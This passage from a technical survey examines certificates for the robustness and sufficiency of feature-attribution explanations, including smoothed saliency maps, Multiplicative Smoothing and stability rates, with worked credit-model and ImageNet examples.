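In the worst case, the model's outcome flips at a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Even then, the outcome keeps its majority for every change smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

For this applicant the radius is 0.071, exactly the distance at which her savings and income change places. The bound is exact here because the credit model's boundary is flat. Ana's vote for income is only 0.53, so her radius is 0.007, half the distance to Ben.

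SmoothGrad's bound needed a limit $M$ on the length of the gradient, because a score can be any size. Membership in a list is either 0 or 1, so the voting bound needs no such limit and works for any explainer, including a black box. A list can also stay the same while the votes behind it shift. Income still comes first if its vote falls from 76% to 51%, whereas any shift changes a score. But the list no longer shows how much more one feature matters than another.

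### Sparsified SmoothGrad

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, were the first to apply this kind of bound to saliency maps. They certify the top-K overlap, which is the number of pixels that the K highest-scoring pixels of two maps have in common. (They count the red, green and blue values of a pixel separately, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries.)

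They began with ordinary SmoothGrad, slightly modified. For each noisy copy they take the absolute gradient and scale it so that the largest entry is 1, then average over the copies. If an entry has average score $z$, it is certain to stay ahead of every entry whose score is at most

$$L(z)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)$$

for all input changes of size up to $\rho$. The 2 is there because the leading entry may fall while the other one rises.

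Sampling error makes the required gap bigger. With $q$ noisy copies and $n$ entries, every average is within

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/0.05)}{2q}}$$

of its true value with 95% probability. SmoothGrad's recommended 50 copies give $c=0.395$, so one entry must lead another by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the certificate can rank them. Levine and colleagues raised the number of copies to 8,192, which reduces $c$ to 0.031, and the certificates were still vacuous. For a variant that averages squared gradients, the best certificate guaranteed an overlap of 0.023%, or about 7 entries out of a list of 30,000.

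The scaling is probably the cause. A few extreme gradients set the top of the scale and squeeze nearly all the other entries towards zero, where the differences between them are smaller than the sampling error. Sparsified SmoothGrad removes the scale. In each noisy copy, it sets the largest fraction $\tau$ of the entries to 1 and the rest to 0, so an entry's average is the share of copies in which it was among the largest. Levine and colleagues also tried a softer version that keeps intermediate values. It gave nearly vacuous certificates until they set the top 1% of entries to 1, after which it did almost as well as full sparsification. This is consistent with a few extreme entries causing the problem.

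With $\rho=0.03$, $\sigma=0.2$ and 8,192 copies, an entry that makes the list in 90% of copies is certain to stay ahead of every entry that makes it in 76% or fewer. The certified overlap is the largest $i$ for which the entry at rank $i$ is certain to stay ahead of the one at rank $2K-i$. For example, suppose that $K$ is 100 and the 80th entry is certain to stay ahead of the 120th and everything below it. Then at least 80 of the original 100 must stay on the list. If fewer stayed, there would be at least 21 new entries, and at least one of them would come from rank 121 or lower. That entry can't have overtaken any of the first 80, so all 80 would still be on the list, which is a contradiction.

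A similar argument applies to single entries. If an entry is among the top $\tau n$ in at least half of the noisy copies, its rank in the smoothed map can't fall below $\tau n/\hat L(\tfrac12)$, where $\hat L$ is $L$ with the sampling error included. With the settings above and $\tau=0.1$, an entry that ranks in the top 10% in at least half of the copies is certain to stay in the top 31%.

The ImageNet experiment used a standard pretrained ResNet-50, 64 pictures, a list of the top fifth of entries, and $\rho=0.03$ with colour values from 0 to 1. Sparsified SmoothGrad gave non-vacuous certificates. Levine and colleagues report the overlap that 60% of pictures reached or exceeded. The certificate compares the published map, computed from 8,192 copies, with the exact average for the changed picture, so it doesn't directly cover a second map that also contains sampling error.

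A map can withstand attacks even when its certificate is vacuous. When Levine and colleagues attacked maps on CIFAR-10, the softer version of their method held up better than SmoothGrad but about as well as the squared-gradient variant, whose certificate on ImageNet was practically zero. They also found that training a network to resist attacks on its predictions did little to make its explanations more robust. On MNIST, the overlap under attack was 58.5% with this training and 57.3% without.

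In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended top-K certificates to other measures of input change, including the largest change in any one colour value. They report about 10% better robustness in experiments, and twice the robustness of earlier methods when computing time is very limited.

### A vote on every pixel

A doctor who knows only that the overlap is 80% can't tell whether the pixels over the lesion are among the 80%. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues assess each pixel's robustness separately. They call this the first certification of individual pixels, although Levine and colleagues' rank certificate had already covered single entries in a weaker form.

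They treat the map as a segmentation, meaning a picture in which a model has given each pixel a label. This lets them use a voting procedure from Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the picture many times and run the explainer on each copy.
2. In each resulting map, label the top K percent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
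3. Use a first batch of copies to guess each pixel's more common label.
4. Use a second batch to test whether that label's true share of the votes exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 75%. (This $\tau$ has nothing to do with the fraction in Sparsified SmoothGrad.)
5. Certify the label if the test succeeds, and otherwise abstain.

The second batch is necessary because the copies used to choose the label would be biased in its favour. The procedure abstains on unstable pixels because, as Fischer and colleagues point out, a single pixel with a close vote could otherwise prevent it from certifying any of them.

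All certified pixels share the same radius,

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

Anani and colleagues' default settings are $\sigma=0.15$, $\tau=0.75$ and 100 copies, which gives $R=0.15\times0.674=0.10$.

Suppose that a pixel over a fish's eye makes the top K percent in 90 of the 100 copies. If its true share were only 75%, it would still get 90 or more votes about once in 7,300 tries. A picture has 50,176 pixels, so around seven of them could pass by luck, but the procedure has to keep the chance of even one false certificate below $\alpha=0.001$. The simplest way to do this, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\alpha$ by the number of pixels and requires a probability below $2\times10^{-8}$ for each. That takes 96 votes out of 100, so the method abstains on the pixel with 90. Fischer and colleagues prefer the Holm correction, which relaxes the requirement as more pixels pass, but it lowers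 the number of votes needed by only one or two unless nearly all pixels pass.

The same calculation explains a result in the appendix of the 2025 paper, where raising $\tau$ to 0.95 reduced every explainer's share of certified pixels to zero. A pixel with a true share of 95% gets all 100 votes about 0.6% of the time, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough evidence to certify a pixel, which would take about 350 unanimous copies.

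Fischer and colleagues' theorem is slightly too strong. It states that a certified pixel gets the same verdict from the procedure everywhere within the radius, but their proof shows only that the label keeps more than half of the votes, and the procedure requires more than $\tau$. A certified pixel can therefore become an abstention within the radius. In the credit model, for example, the applicant with income 0.50 and savings 0.60 has a 76% vote for income, so with exact voting and $\tau=0.75$ the procedure certifies income within a radius of 0.067. An applicant with income 0.52 and savings 0.58 is only 0.028 away, but her vote for income is 66%, so the procedure abstains. Anani and colleagues repeat the stronger claim when they write that their scores for robustness and localisation stay the same within the radius.

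An auditor can still use the weaker guarantee to compare two maps. For a pixel to go from certified "important" to certified "unimportant", its vote has to fall from above 75% to below 25%, which takes an input change of more than $2R$. If two pictures are closer than that and their maps contain opposite certificates for the same pixel, one of the maps has a sampling error or a computational mistake.

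*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies the same idea to the inside of a network. It votes on which components belong to a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, and abstains on unstable components. It randomly deletes examples from the dataset used to find the circuit, so its guarantee covers changes to that dataset, not to an input.

### Twelve explainers compared

Anani and colleagues certified 12 explainers on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 of the pictures that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence, so the results may be better than they would be for harder pictures. They computed each map both at the input and at the network's final spatial layer, where the maps are much coarser.

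RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and scores each pixel by the average prediction when that pixel is visible, had the highest share of certified pixels at the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction backwards through the network by fixed rules, came second. Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels. All the explainers did better at the final layer, where the plain gradient and its variant guided backpropagation did best on ResNet-18. But their maps there showed almost the same grid pattern for every picture, so they were stable but uninformative.

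A short list also makes the share of certified pixels easy to inflate. If an explainer ranked the pixels at random for each noisy copy, each pixel would be off the list in 90% of copies at $K=10$. With enough copies, the method would certify every pixel as unimportant and the explainer would score 100%. The share certified as important is harder to inflate this way.

The second measure, Certified GridPG, tests localisation. Anani and colleagues put four pictures of different classes into a two-by-two grid and explained the prediction for one of the classes. The score is the fraction of certified important pixels that lie in the correct quarter, so random placement gives 25%. LRP, RISE and Occlusion (which slides a blank patch across the picture) had nearly perfect scores at the input with $K=10$.

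Part of the improvement at small $K$ is arithmetic, because the correct quarter contains only 25% of the pixels. An explainer that certified its full list could therefore score at most 50% at $K=50$ and 83% at $K=30$, but one that abstains on most of its list can exceed these limits. On Wide ResNet-50-2 and ResNet-152, for example, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients had some of the highest localisation scores at the input with hardly any certified pixels. A localisation score therefore means little unless the share of certified pixels is reported with it.

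The third measure tests faithfulness. Anani and colleagues deleted the certified important pixels from the picture, starting with the shortest list, and recorded how fast ResNet-18's confidence in its prediction fell. At the input, confidence fell fastest for LRP and RISE and slowest for Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer. This comparison favours explainers with many certified pixels, because their lists remove more of the picture. At the final layer, the first deletion changed the prediction for most explainers, including the two with the uninformative grid patterns. Anani and colleagues suggest that deleting a grid of pixels disrupts the network whether or not those pixels matter.

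They conclude that LRP and RISE offer the best balance, which seems right for pictures at the input layer. RISE also did well on the transformer, where they didn't test LRP. However, certifying RISE takes far more computation than certifying the plain gradient. RISE uses 6,000 masks for each map, so 100 noisy copies of one picture require 600,000 runs of the model, while the plain gradient needs 100 backward passes. The voting also adds some time. For segmentation with 100 copies on one graphics card, Fischer and colleagues needed 14 to 19 seconds for a picture of 480 by 480 pixels and 70 to 93 seconds for a large street scene when they ran the network at a single scale.

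### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed map, not to the map the explainer normally produces. The smoothed map comes from a vote over noisy copies of the picture, which doesn't include the explainer's map for the original. If someone altered the explainer to return a completely different map for that exact picture only, the votes and the certificate would stay the same. A hospital that shows doctors an ordinary Grad-CAM map therefore can't cite the smoothed map's certificate as evidence that the ordinary map is robust.

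The noise is also far larger than the changes it protects against. At $\sigma=0.15$, each colour value typically moves by 38 of 255 grey levels. The noise over the whole picture has a length of about 58, almost 600 times the certified radius. The certified list describes what the explainer highlights in very grainy versions of the picture, which may differ from what it highlights in the clean one.

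In *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023) certify the top pixels of the original map without smoothing. Their method, CORGI, works on class activation maps, which are weighted sums of the last convolutional layer's outputs. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every pixel of the map and checks that the smallest lower bound among the listed pixels is above the largest upper bound among the rest. For one "no entry" sign and a list of 15 pixels, it certified changes of up to 0.0009 in every colour value. That is less than a quarter of a grey level, so no other picture in the usual 8-bit format falls within the radius. An attack at 0.002 removed one of the 15 pixels, so the true safe radius was at most about twice the certified one. On average, the smallest successful attack was four to five times the certified radius. The network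 had only four small convolutional layers.

The smoothed certificates reach further, but not far. The table converts each radius into the number of colour values, out of 150,528, that could change by a single grey level:

| Certificate | Radius | Values that can change by one grey level |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K overlap, Levine and colleagues | 0.03 | 58 |
| Pixel labels, $\sigma=0.15$ | 0.10 | 650 |
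| Pixel labels, $\sigma=0.25$ | 0.17 | 1,879 |
| Pixel labels, $\sigma=0.33$ | 0.22 | 3,147 |

Brightening the whole picture by one grey level makes a change of size 1.5, and turning one black pixel white makes a change of 1.7. Rounding the colour values to whole grey levels after resizing a photograph typically makes a change of about 0.44, twice the largest radius in the table. Most of these harmless changes probably leave the list nearly intact, because the certificate allows for the worst possible direction and they are rarely in that direction. But the proof doesn't cover them, let alone a second photograph of the same skin lesion or a different camera.

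The same voting could be more useful for credit data, where a few features hold all the information. With 20 standardised features, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\tau=0.75$, the radius is 0.34, or about a third of a standard deviation if only one feature changes. The correction for multiple tests is also milder, so 91 votes out of 100 are enough to certify that a feature belongs among the main reasons for a refusal. Gaussian noise makes no sense for categorical features such as housing status, but smoothing over random masks is an alternative. Levine and colleagues and Anani and colleagues tested only images, so it is unknown how many of a lender's reasons would get a certificate.

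## Certificates that the highlighted features are enough for the prediction

A certified list of pixels can stay the same under every small change to a picture and still have little to do with the prediction, as the near-identical grid patterns at ResNet-18's final layer showed. Another kind of certificate tests whether the list is sufficient, meaning that the model makes the same prediction with every other feature hidden as it does on the complete input. The certificate guarantees that the prediction also stays the same when some of the hidden features are restored.

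A sufficient list can still fail this further test. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) gave a vision transformer a picture of a goldfish, which it recognised with 98.7% confidence. They kept the quarter of the picture that SHAP scored highest and hid the rest. The model still predicted "goldfish", with 95.9% confidence. When they revealed one more square of 28 by 28 pixels, about 1.6% of the picture, the prediction changed to "axolotl", a kind of salamander, with 55.1% confidence.

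### What a sufficient list tells an auditor

The earlier certificates compare explanations with each other, so an explainer that ignores the model can pass them. A sufficiency test checks whether the model's prediction stays the same when only the highlighted features are kept. If they leave out a feature the prediction depends on, the prediction changes and the explanation fails. An explanation that highlights every feature always passes, so passing is informative only when few features are highlighted.

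A short list that passes the test may not be the only one. Suppose Ana has income 0.50 and savings 0.51, and a hidden feature counts as 1, the best possible value. With both features hidden, the credit model accepts her. With only her income visible, it scores her 0.50, below the cut-off of 0.60, and refuses her. Revealing her savings changes nothing, so income is a sufficient list. But savings is also sufficient, because it gives 0.51 on its own, which is still below the cut-off. The test therefore proves that her income is enough for a refusal, but not that it is the reason she was refused.

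The result also depends on the baseline, the value given to hidden features. If that value is 0, the model refuses an applicant whose features are all hidden, so the empty list is sufficient for every refusal.

Xue and colleagues call a list of features stable if the prediction stays the same no matter which other features are added back. Checking this directly takes one run of the model for every possible addition. For a table with 20 features, 5 of them on the list, that is $2^{15}$ or 32,768 runs, which most credit models can finish in seconds, so an auditor of such a model doesn't need a theorem. But for a picture cut into 64 squares, 16 of them on the list, the same check takes about 280 trillion runs.

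For inputs of that size, Xue and colleagues certify two weaker properties. A list is incrementally stable with radius $r$ if adding up to $r$ features to it never changes the prediction. It is decrementally stable with radius $r$ if hiding up to $r$ unlisted features from the complete input never changes the prediction.

### Multiplicative Smoothing

Their method, Multiplicative Smoothing, replaces the original model $h$ by an average over randomly masked copies of the input. Each copy keeps a feature with probability $\lambda$ and sets it to zero otherwise:

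$$f(x)=\mathbb E_s\big[h(x\odot s)\big],\qquad \Pr[s_i=1]=\lambda .$$

Revealing one more feature can change only the share $\lambda$ of copies in which that feature is visible. Since $h$ outputs probabilities between 0 and 1, each class probability in the average moves by at most $\lambda$, and revealing $r$ features moves it by at most $r\lambda$. The smoothed model is therefore $\lambda$-Lipschitz with respect to masking, whatever the original model was.

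The prediction changes only if the leading class falls to the level of another. In the worst case the leader drops by $r\lambda$ while the runner-up rises by $r\lambda$, so the certified radius is

$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest class probabilities of the smoothed model. For incremental stability these come from the list alone, and for decremental stability from the complete input. (Strictly, the number of features must be below this value, because at equality the two classes could tie.)

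For example, let $\lambda=1/8$ and suppose that the smoothed model, given only the 16 listed squares, assigns 0.80 to "goldfish" and 0.10 to "axolotl". The radius is $0.70/0.25=2.8$, so the certificate covers all 1,176 ways to add one or two of the 48 hidden squares. Adding two squares can, at worst, lower "goldfish" to 0.55 and raise "axolotl" to 0.35. Adding three could lower "goldfish" to 0.425 and raise "axolotl" to 0.475, which would change the prediction.

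Computing the average exactly would normally take a run for every possible mask. Xue and colleagues avoid this by linking the features' masks. They assign each square a random slot on a dial with 64 slots, and a window on the dial shows the squares in 8 neighbouring slots. Turning the window through its 64 positions gives 64 masks, and every square is visible in exactly 8 of them. The proof requires each feature to be visible in this share of the masks, but it doesn't require features to be masked independently. The 64 runs therefore give the exact average, and the certificate has no sampling error.

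Independent masks would allow slightly larger radii, because the chance that a copy shows at least one of $r$ revealed features would be $1-(1-\lambda)^r$, which is less than $r\lambda$. At $\lambda=1/8$, a completely confident model could get a certificate for five added features instead of four. But the average would have to be estimated from random masks, so the certificate would hold only with high probability.

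### Why additive noise doesn't work

Most smoothing methods add noise instead of multiplying by it. Xue and colleagues show that adding noise to the mask can partly reveal hidden features. For example, noise might change a hidden feature's mask value from 0 to 0.3, so the model receives the feature at 30% of its strength. The smoothed prediction, which is supposed to use only the listed features, then also depends on features outside the list.

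Adding Gaussian noise to the pixels, as in the certificates for pixel lists, avoids the leak but only certifies changes much smaller than revealing a square. One square contains 2,352 colour values. If they are around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, revealing the square moves the picture by about 24 in Euclidean distance, while the largest radius in the previous section's table was 0.22. Even if 99% of the noisy copies agreed on the class, a radius of 24 would need noise with a standard deviation of about 10, which would make the picture unrecognisable.

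### Certified radii and lost accuracy

The gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so no certificate from Multiplicative Smoothing covers more than $1/(2\lambda)$ features. A larger radius requires hiding more of the input, which costs accuracy. An early draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* gives the accuracy of two smoothed models, a vision transformer on ImageNet pictures and the language model RoBERTa on the emotions in tweets:

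| Share of features kept, $\lambda$ | Largest possible radius | Vision transformer | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 0 | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 1/4 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

With a guarantee for at most two squares or two words, the vision transformer loses 23 percentage points of accuracy and RoBERTa loses 44. Xue and colleagues describe the drop as small. They fine-tuned their models for five epochs on randomly masked inputs, which probably reduced the drop, but ResNet-50 still lost a lot of accuracy.

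Researchers certified explanations for 2,000 ImageNet pictures, using a vision transformer and listing the top quarter of features by SHAP score. Their post on DebugML, a research blog, reports that at $\lambda=1/8$ about 20% of the pictures had a list that was both sufficient and incrementally stable to a radius of at least 1% of the picture. One square is 1.6% of the picture, so at most about a fifth of the lists were guaranteed against even one added square.

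Decremental radii were larger than incremental radii. At $\lambda=1/8$, the model receives on average 8 of the 64 squares when it starts from the complete picture, but only 2 when it starts from a list of 16, so it is much less confident in its prediction from the list.

Xue and colleagues also searched for additions that change the prediction, and often found none until they had added up to half of the picture. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the certified radii, which can't exceed 6% of the picture at $\lambda=1/8$, are very conservative. Certifying full stability this way isn't feasible, because for a list of 16 squares both radii would have to be about 24. That requires a $\lambda$ of about 1/48, which leaves one or two squares visible in the complete picture.

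These radii are small enough that brute force is a serious alternative. An auditor can test the original model on all 1,176 additions of one or two squares, which gives a guarantee at least as large as any certificate at $\lambda=1/4$ without reducing accuracy. Testing up to four squares, the limit at $\lambda=1/8$, takes 213,052 runs per picture, far more than the 64 that Multiplicative Smoothing needs. Smoothing also makes the model more stable, so the smoothed model may pass where the original fails.

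### The stability rate

Two years later, Xue and Wong worked with three colleagues on a guarantee that needs no smoothing. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, they no longer ask whether every addition preserves the prediction, but how many do. The stability rate of a list $\alpha$ at radius $r$ is

$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'}\big[f(x\odot\alpha')\text{ and }f(x\odot\alpha)\text{ give the same class}\big],$$

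where $\alpha'$ is a random choice, with equal probabilities, among all sets that add up to $r$ features to the list. A rate of 1 means that the list is incrementally stable.

Explanations that look alike can have different stability rates. In one example on DebugML, LIME and SHAP highlight largely the same parts of a picture, but at a radius of 2 the stability rate is 0.37 for the LIME list and 0.76 for the SHAP list.

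To estimate the rate, draw $N$ random additions, run the model on each, and count how often the prediction stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, this gives $\ln(40)/0.02=184.4$, so 185 runs are enough. The number doesn't depend on the input size or the model. An error of 0.01 at the same confidence takes 18,445 runs. The published experiments used 150, which is enough for an error of 0.1 at 90% confidence.

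The method assumes nothing about the model's smoothness, so its guarantee applies to the model people use, at its full accuracy. It also gives useful results at radii where Multiplicative Smoothing can't certify anything. The early draft reports radii up to two orders of magnitude larger on the vision transformer. These radii come from different guarantees, though, since Multiplicative Smoothing covers every addition of features and this method covers most random ones.

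The difference matters if a single feature can overturn the prediction. The 2025 experiments cut each picture into 196 squares and highlighted 49. If revealing one of the 147 hidden squares always changes the prediction, only 1.4% of the possible additions at a radius of 2 include that square, so 150 random additions miss it about 13% of the time. The researchers also offer a test for what they call hard stability, in which all the sampled additions must preserve the prediction. With 150 successes, an auditor can be 95% sure that at most 2% of additions fail, but about 200 additions could still fail. Revealing each hidden square on its own takes 147 runs and is certain to find the one that changes the prediction. The researchers acknowledge that a statistical guarantee may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

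There are far more ways to add about half of the 147 hidden squares than to add nearly all of them. Under this definition, a random addition of "up to 100" squares therefore usually contains between 60 and 90, and raising the radius further hardly changes the rate. A high stability rate at radius 100 is almost no evidence of what happens when 100 squares are added back. The paper mentions an alternative that fixes the exact number of added features and takes the worst rate over all the sizes, which would be better for an audit.

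Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least one half, generally raised the measured stability rate, most clearly for the ResNets. The paper also proves a lower bound on the rate, and smoothing multiplies the bound's distance from 1 by $\lambda$. But the proof holds the model's distance from the decision boundary fixed, and smoothing can shrink that too. For example, if a model adds up contributions from the visible features and decides by the sign of the total, smoothing multiplies every total by $\lambda$ and changes no predictions. The experiments are therefore better evidence for mild smoothing than the theorem is.

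### Which explainers find sufficient lists

Xue and colleagues compared SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients by how many features each needed. They added features in the order of each explainer's scores until the list was sufficient and had both an incremental and a decremental radius of at least 1. On 250 inputs for each of three models, SHAP tended to need the fewest features and plain gradients the most. Many of the curves were close together, and Xue and colleagues don't consider the ranking decisive.

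The 2025 experiments used lists of the top quarter of the features and compared stability rates on 2,000 pictures and 10,653 tweets. For the vision models, LIME and SHAP had the highest rates, followed by Integrated Gradients and MFABA, another gradient-based method. All four did better than a random list. The differences were small for RoBERTa. The certificates from Multiplicative Smoothing barely distinguished the explainers on any model, because nearly all the radii were tiny.

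SHAP did well in both comparisons, but the test favors it because the test hides features the same way LIME and SHAP do. Plain gradients can do poorly on this test and still correctly describe the effects of tiny changes.

### Masked inputs are unlike real ones

A model trained on complete pictures has rarely seen one with three quarters missing, so its prediction for such a picture may reflect the gaps as much as the visible content. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a medical example. A vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. Hiding irrelevant parts of the scan changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Over many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when it left the central squares visible, where a tumour is most likely.

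This bias can make a sufficiency test too strict or too lenient. A list that covers the tumour may fail because the black squares around it push the model towards classifying the scan as healthy. If the model already classifies the full scan as healthy, almost any list may pass, just as the empty list passed for every refusal in the credit model. The objection is more serious for the stability rate than for Multiplicative Smoothing as Xue and colleagues tested it, because they had fine-tuned the model on masked inputs. The 2025 paper lists the choice of masking method as a limitation.

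Sridhar and colleagues reply that the bias is often shallow and easy to correct. Their method, MCal, leaves the model alone and applies a linear correction to its raw output scores $z$:

$$R(z)=Wz+b.$$

They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete input as often as possible. The fitting problem is convex, so ordinary optimisation finds the best correction of this form. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs, with zero meaning no difference. In tests on eight medical datasets, the correction reduced this measure from 0.17 to 0.009 on one image dataset and from 0.10 to 0.00002 on one tabular dataset. On the brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also preserved the model's confidence better after the correction.

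XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees, has its own way of handling missing values. On two of the three tabular datasets, this method made the bias worse than filling in averages did. The result matters for credit models because many of them are boosted trees.

The reply is only partly convincing. The measure covers overall class frequencies, so a model could score zero and still be wrong about many individual masked scans. The fitting also rewards keeping the original prediction even when masking has removed the evidence for it, for example by hiding the tumour. This could make lists look more sufficient than they are, although a correction for two classes has only six parameters and can do little more than shift the balance between them.

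Neither certificate assumes anything about the model's form, so both work on a corrected model. However, they are useful only if the lender also uses the corrected model to make decisions. An easier safeguard is to run the same test on the empty list and on random lists of the same length. If these pass about as often as the explainer's list, the certificate provides little information about which features matter.

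## Experiments on whether stable explanations are correct

Unlike a sufficiency test, a Lipschitz bound doesn't check the explanation against the model, so two useless explainers can easily satisfy it. One returns the same scores for everyone, and *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) also uses it as an example of stability without fidelity. The other divides every score in an ordinary attribution by 100, which makes the Lipschitz constant 100 times smaller. The features keep their order and relative weights, so an explanation that flipped between two similar applicants still flips.

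### Conditions that exclude trivial explanations

Lin and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked which removal-based explainer is the most robust. They treat an explainer as a matrix that turns the predictions for all $2^d$ subsets of features into $d$ scores. A matrix of zeros is perfectly robust and explains nothing, so they consider three further conditions:

- Boundedness: a feature's score lies between the smallest and the largest change that adding it makes to the prediction.
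- Efficiency: the scores add up to the prediction with all features minus the prediction with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every subset get the same score.

Dividing the scores by 100 breaks efficiency unless the two predictions are equal. Boundedness also fixes the explainer's factor in Lin and colleagues' robustness theorem at $2\sqrt d$, so shrinking the scores cannot improve the certificate. The certificate then depends mainly on the model, and they conclude that robust attributions largely require a robust model.

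Boundedness and efficiency still allow contradictory explanations. In the credit model with a baseline of zero, an explainer that always adds income before savings gives both Ana and Ben (0, 0.50). One that always adds savings first gives them both (0.50, 0). Both explainers are stable and meet the two conditions, but they attribute the output to different features. Requiring symmetry rules out both explainers and leaves only the Shapley value, but Létoffé and colleagues found smooth models whose Shapley values are misleading.

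The alternative is to measure how well the scores predict the model's behaviour. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) does this by drawing random changes $I$ to the input and comparing the effect that the attribution predicts with the actual one:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x)=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi(x)-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Lower infidelity is better. If an attribution has zero infidelity, dividing it by 100 gives it 98% of the infidelity of an attribution that is zero everywhere. But many other faithfulness scores use a correlation or just the order of the features, and dividing the attribution by 100 changes neither. An auditor who combines one of these scores with a Lipschitz bound would rate the shrunken explainer as 100 times more stable and equally faithful.

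### When a correct explanation has to change

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income alone if they have at least 24 months of credit history, and on savings alone if they have less. Two applicants each have income and savings of 0.50, but the first has 25 months of history and the second has 23. Both score 0.50, and the lender refuses them. The correct reason is low income for the first and low savings for the second. An explainer that gave them nearly the same reasons would be wrong about at least one.

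Infidelity shows how wrong. Write $R(x)=f(x)-f(x-I)$ for the model's response to a change $I$, and $\|\cdot\|$ for the root mean square over all the random changes. By the triangle inequality, for any two inputs

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{INFD}(x)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{INFD}(x')}\ \ge\ \Big|\,\big\|I^\top(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))\big\|-\big\|R(x)-R(x')\big\|\,\Big| .$$

The explanation has to change about as much as the model's responses do. If it changes much more or much less, at least one of the two explanations is inaccurate. A Lipschitz bound limits only how much the explanation changes.

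For the two applicants, let $I$ be normal noise on income and savings with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model's responses differ by $1.41\sigma$. If a certificate guarantees that the attribution moves by no more than 0.1, the two errors add up to at least $1.31\sigma$, so one is at least $0.66\sigma$. An attribution of zero for every feature would have an error of $\sigma$.

The results depend heavily on the size of the random changes. Sarpong and Commey argue that the conflict is between describing the model at one point and describing it on average over a neighbourhood, rather than strictly between stability and fidelity. With normal noise, minimising infidelity gives the same slopes as C-LIME's least-squares fit, so the best possible explanation for Ana by this measure is (0.53, 0.47) at $\sigma=0.1$ and (1, 0) at $\sigma=0.001$. A test with wide noise favours a smoothed explainer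 by construction. This may partly explain why *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan and Ji, 2022) reports large gains in a faithfulness score from smoothing attributions over noisy copies of the input, since it also computes that score under noise.

### Blaming the explainer for the network

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticises how stability tests choose similar inputs. Most tests use inputs that look alike or lie close together, but the network may process such inputs very differently, and the resulting differences in explanations are then wrongly attributed to the explainer. In one example, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies of an image when uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel was added, and 85% when the noise was up to 0.06.

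They call $\tilde x$ similar to $x$ only if the network's output is also close:

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho,$$

where $F_y$ is the logit, the network's raw score for the predicted class. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the explanation of $x$ and the explanations of similar inputs. To find those inputs, they train a separate image generator for each picture, on about 1,500 copies of it.

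One study compared eight explainers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset, it trained one network properly and stopped training another after one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the two networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on the accurate network and fourth on the inaccurate one. OSR ranked the explainers in the same order on both networks, for every dataset.

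Kiourti and colleagues see this consistency as a sign that OSR measures the explainer and not the network. This is weak evidence because OSR uses raw distances, so an explainer with tiny scores would rank first on any network.

The new definition of similarity has problems too. It can count two inputs as similar even when they get the same output for different reasons. Ana and Ben satisfy it even with $\delta=0$, because they have the same score and are 0.014 apart. OSR would count the change in the plain gradient between them as instability, although the gradient is right for both. In the image experiments $\delta$ was 5, which is very permissive. With two classes, a drop of 5 in one logit can take a probability from 99.3% to 50%. The published loss function for the generator also seems to have an inequality reversed. Its penalty disappears only when the logit has fallen by at least $\delta$,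 which rewards images that fall outside the definition or on its edge. The generated images that Kiourti and colleagues show stay within $\delta$, so their code probably differs from the formula.

Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust explainer but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and a similar method, Input × Gradient, were less robust and had higher fidelity. They ask whether this reflects a general trade-off. Some of the gap probably comes from their fidelity score, which sets random groups of pixels to a baseline and correlates the drop in the logit with the sum of those pixels' scores. For a linear model, the Integrated Gradients scores add up to exactly the drop, so the correlation is perfect. SmoothGrad returns the model's exact weights but doesn't multiply them by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so its correlation is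 usually lower. Its low fidelity may therefore have little to do with smoothing.

### Astuteness and faithfulness on credit data

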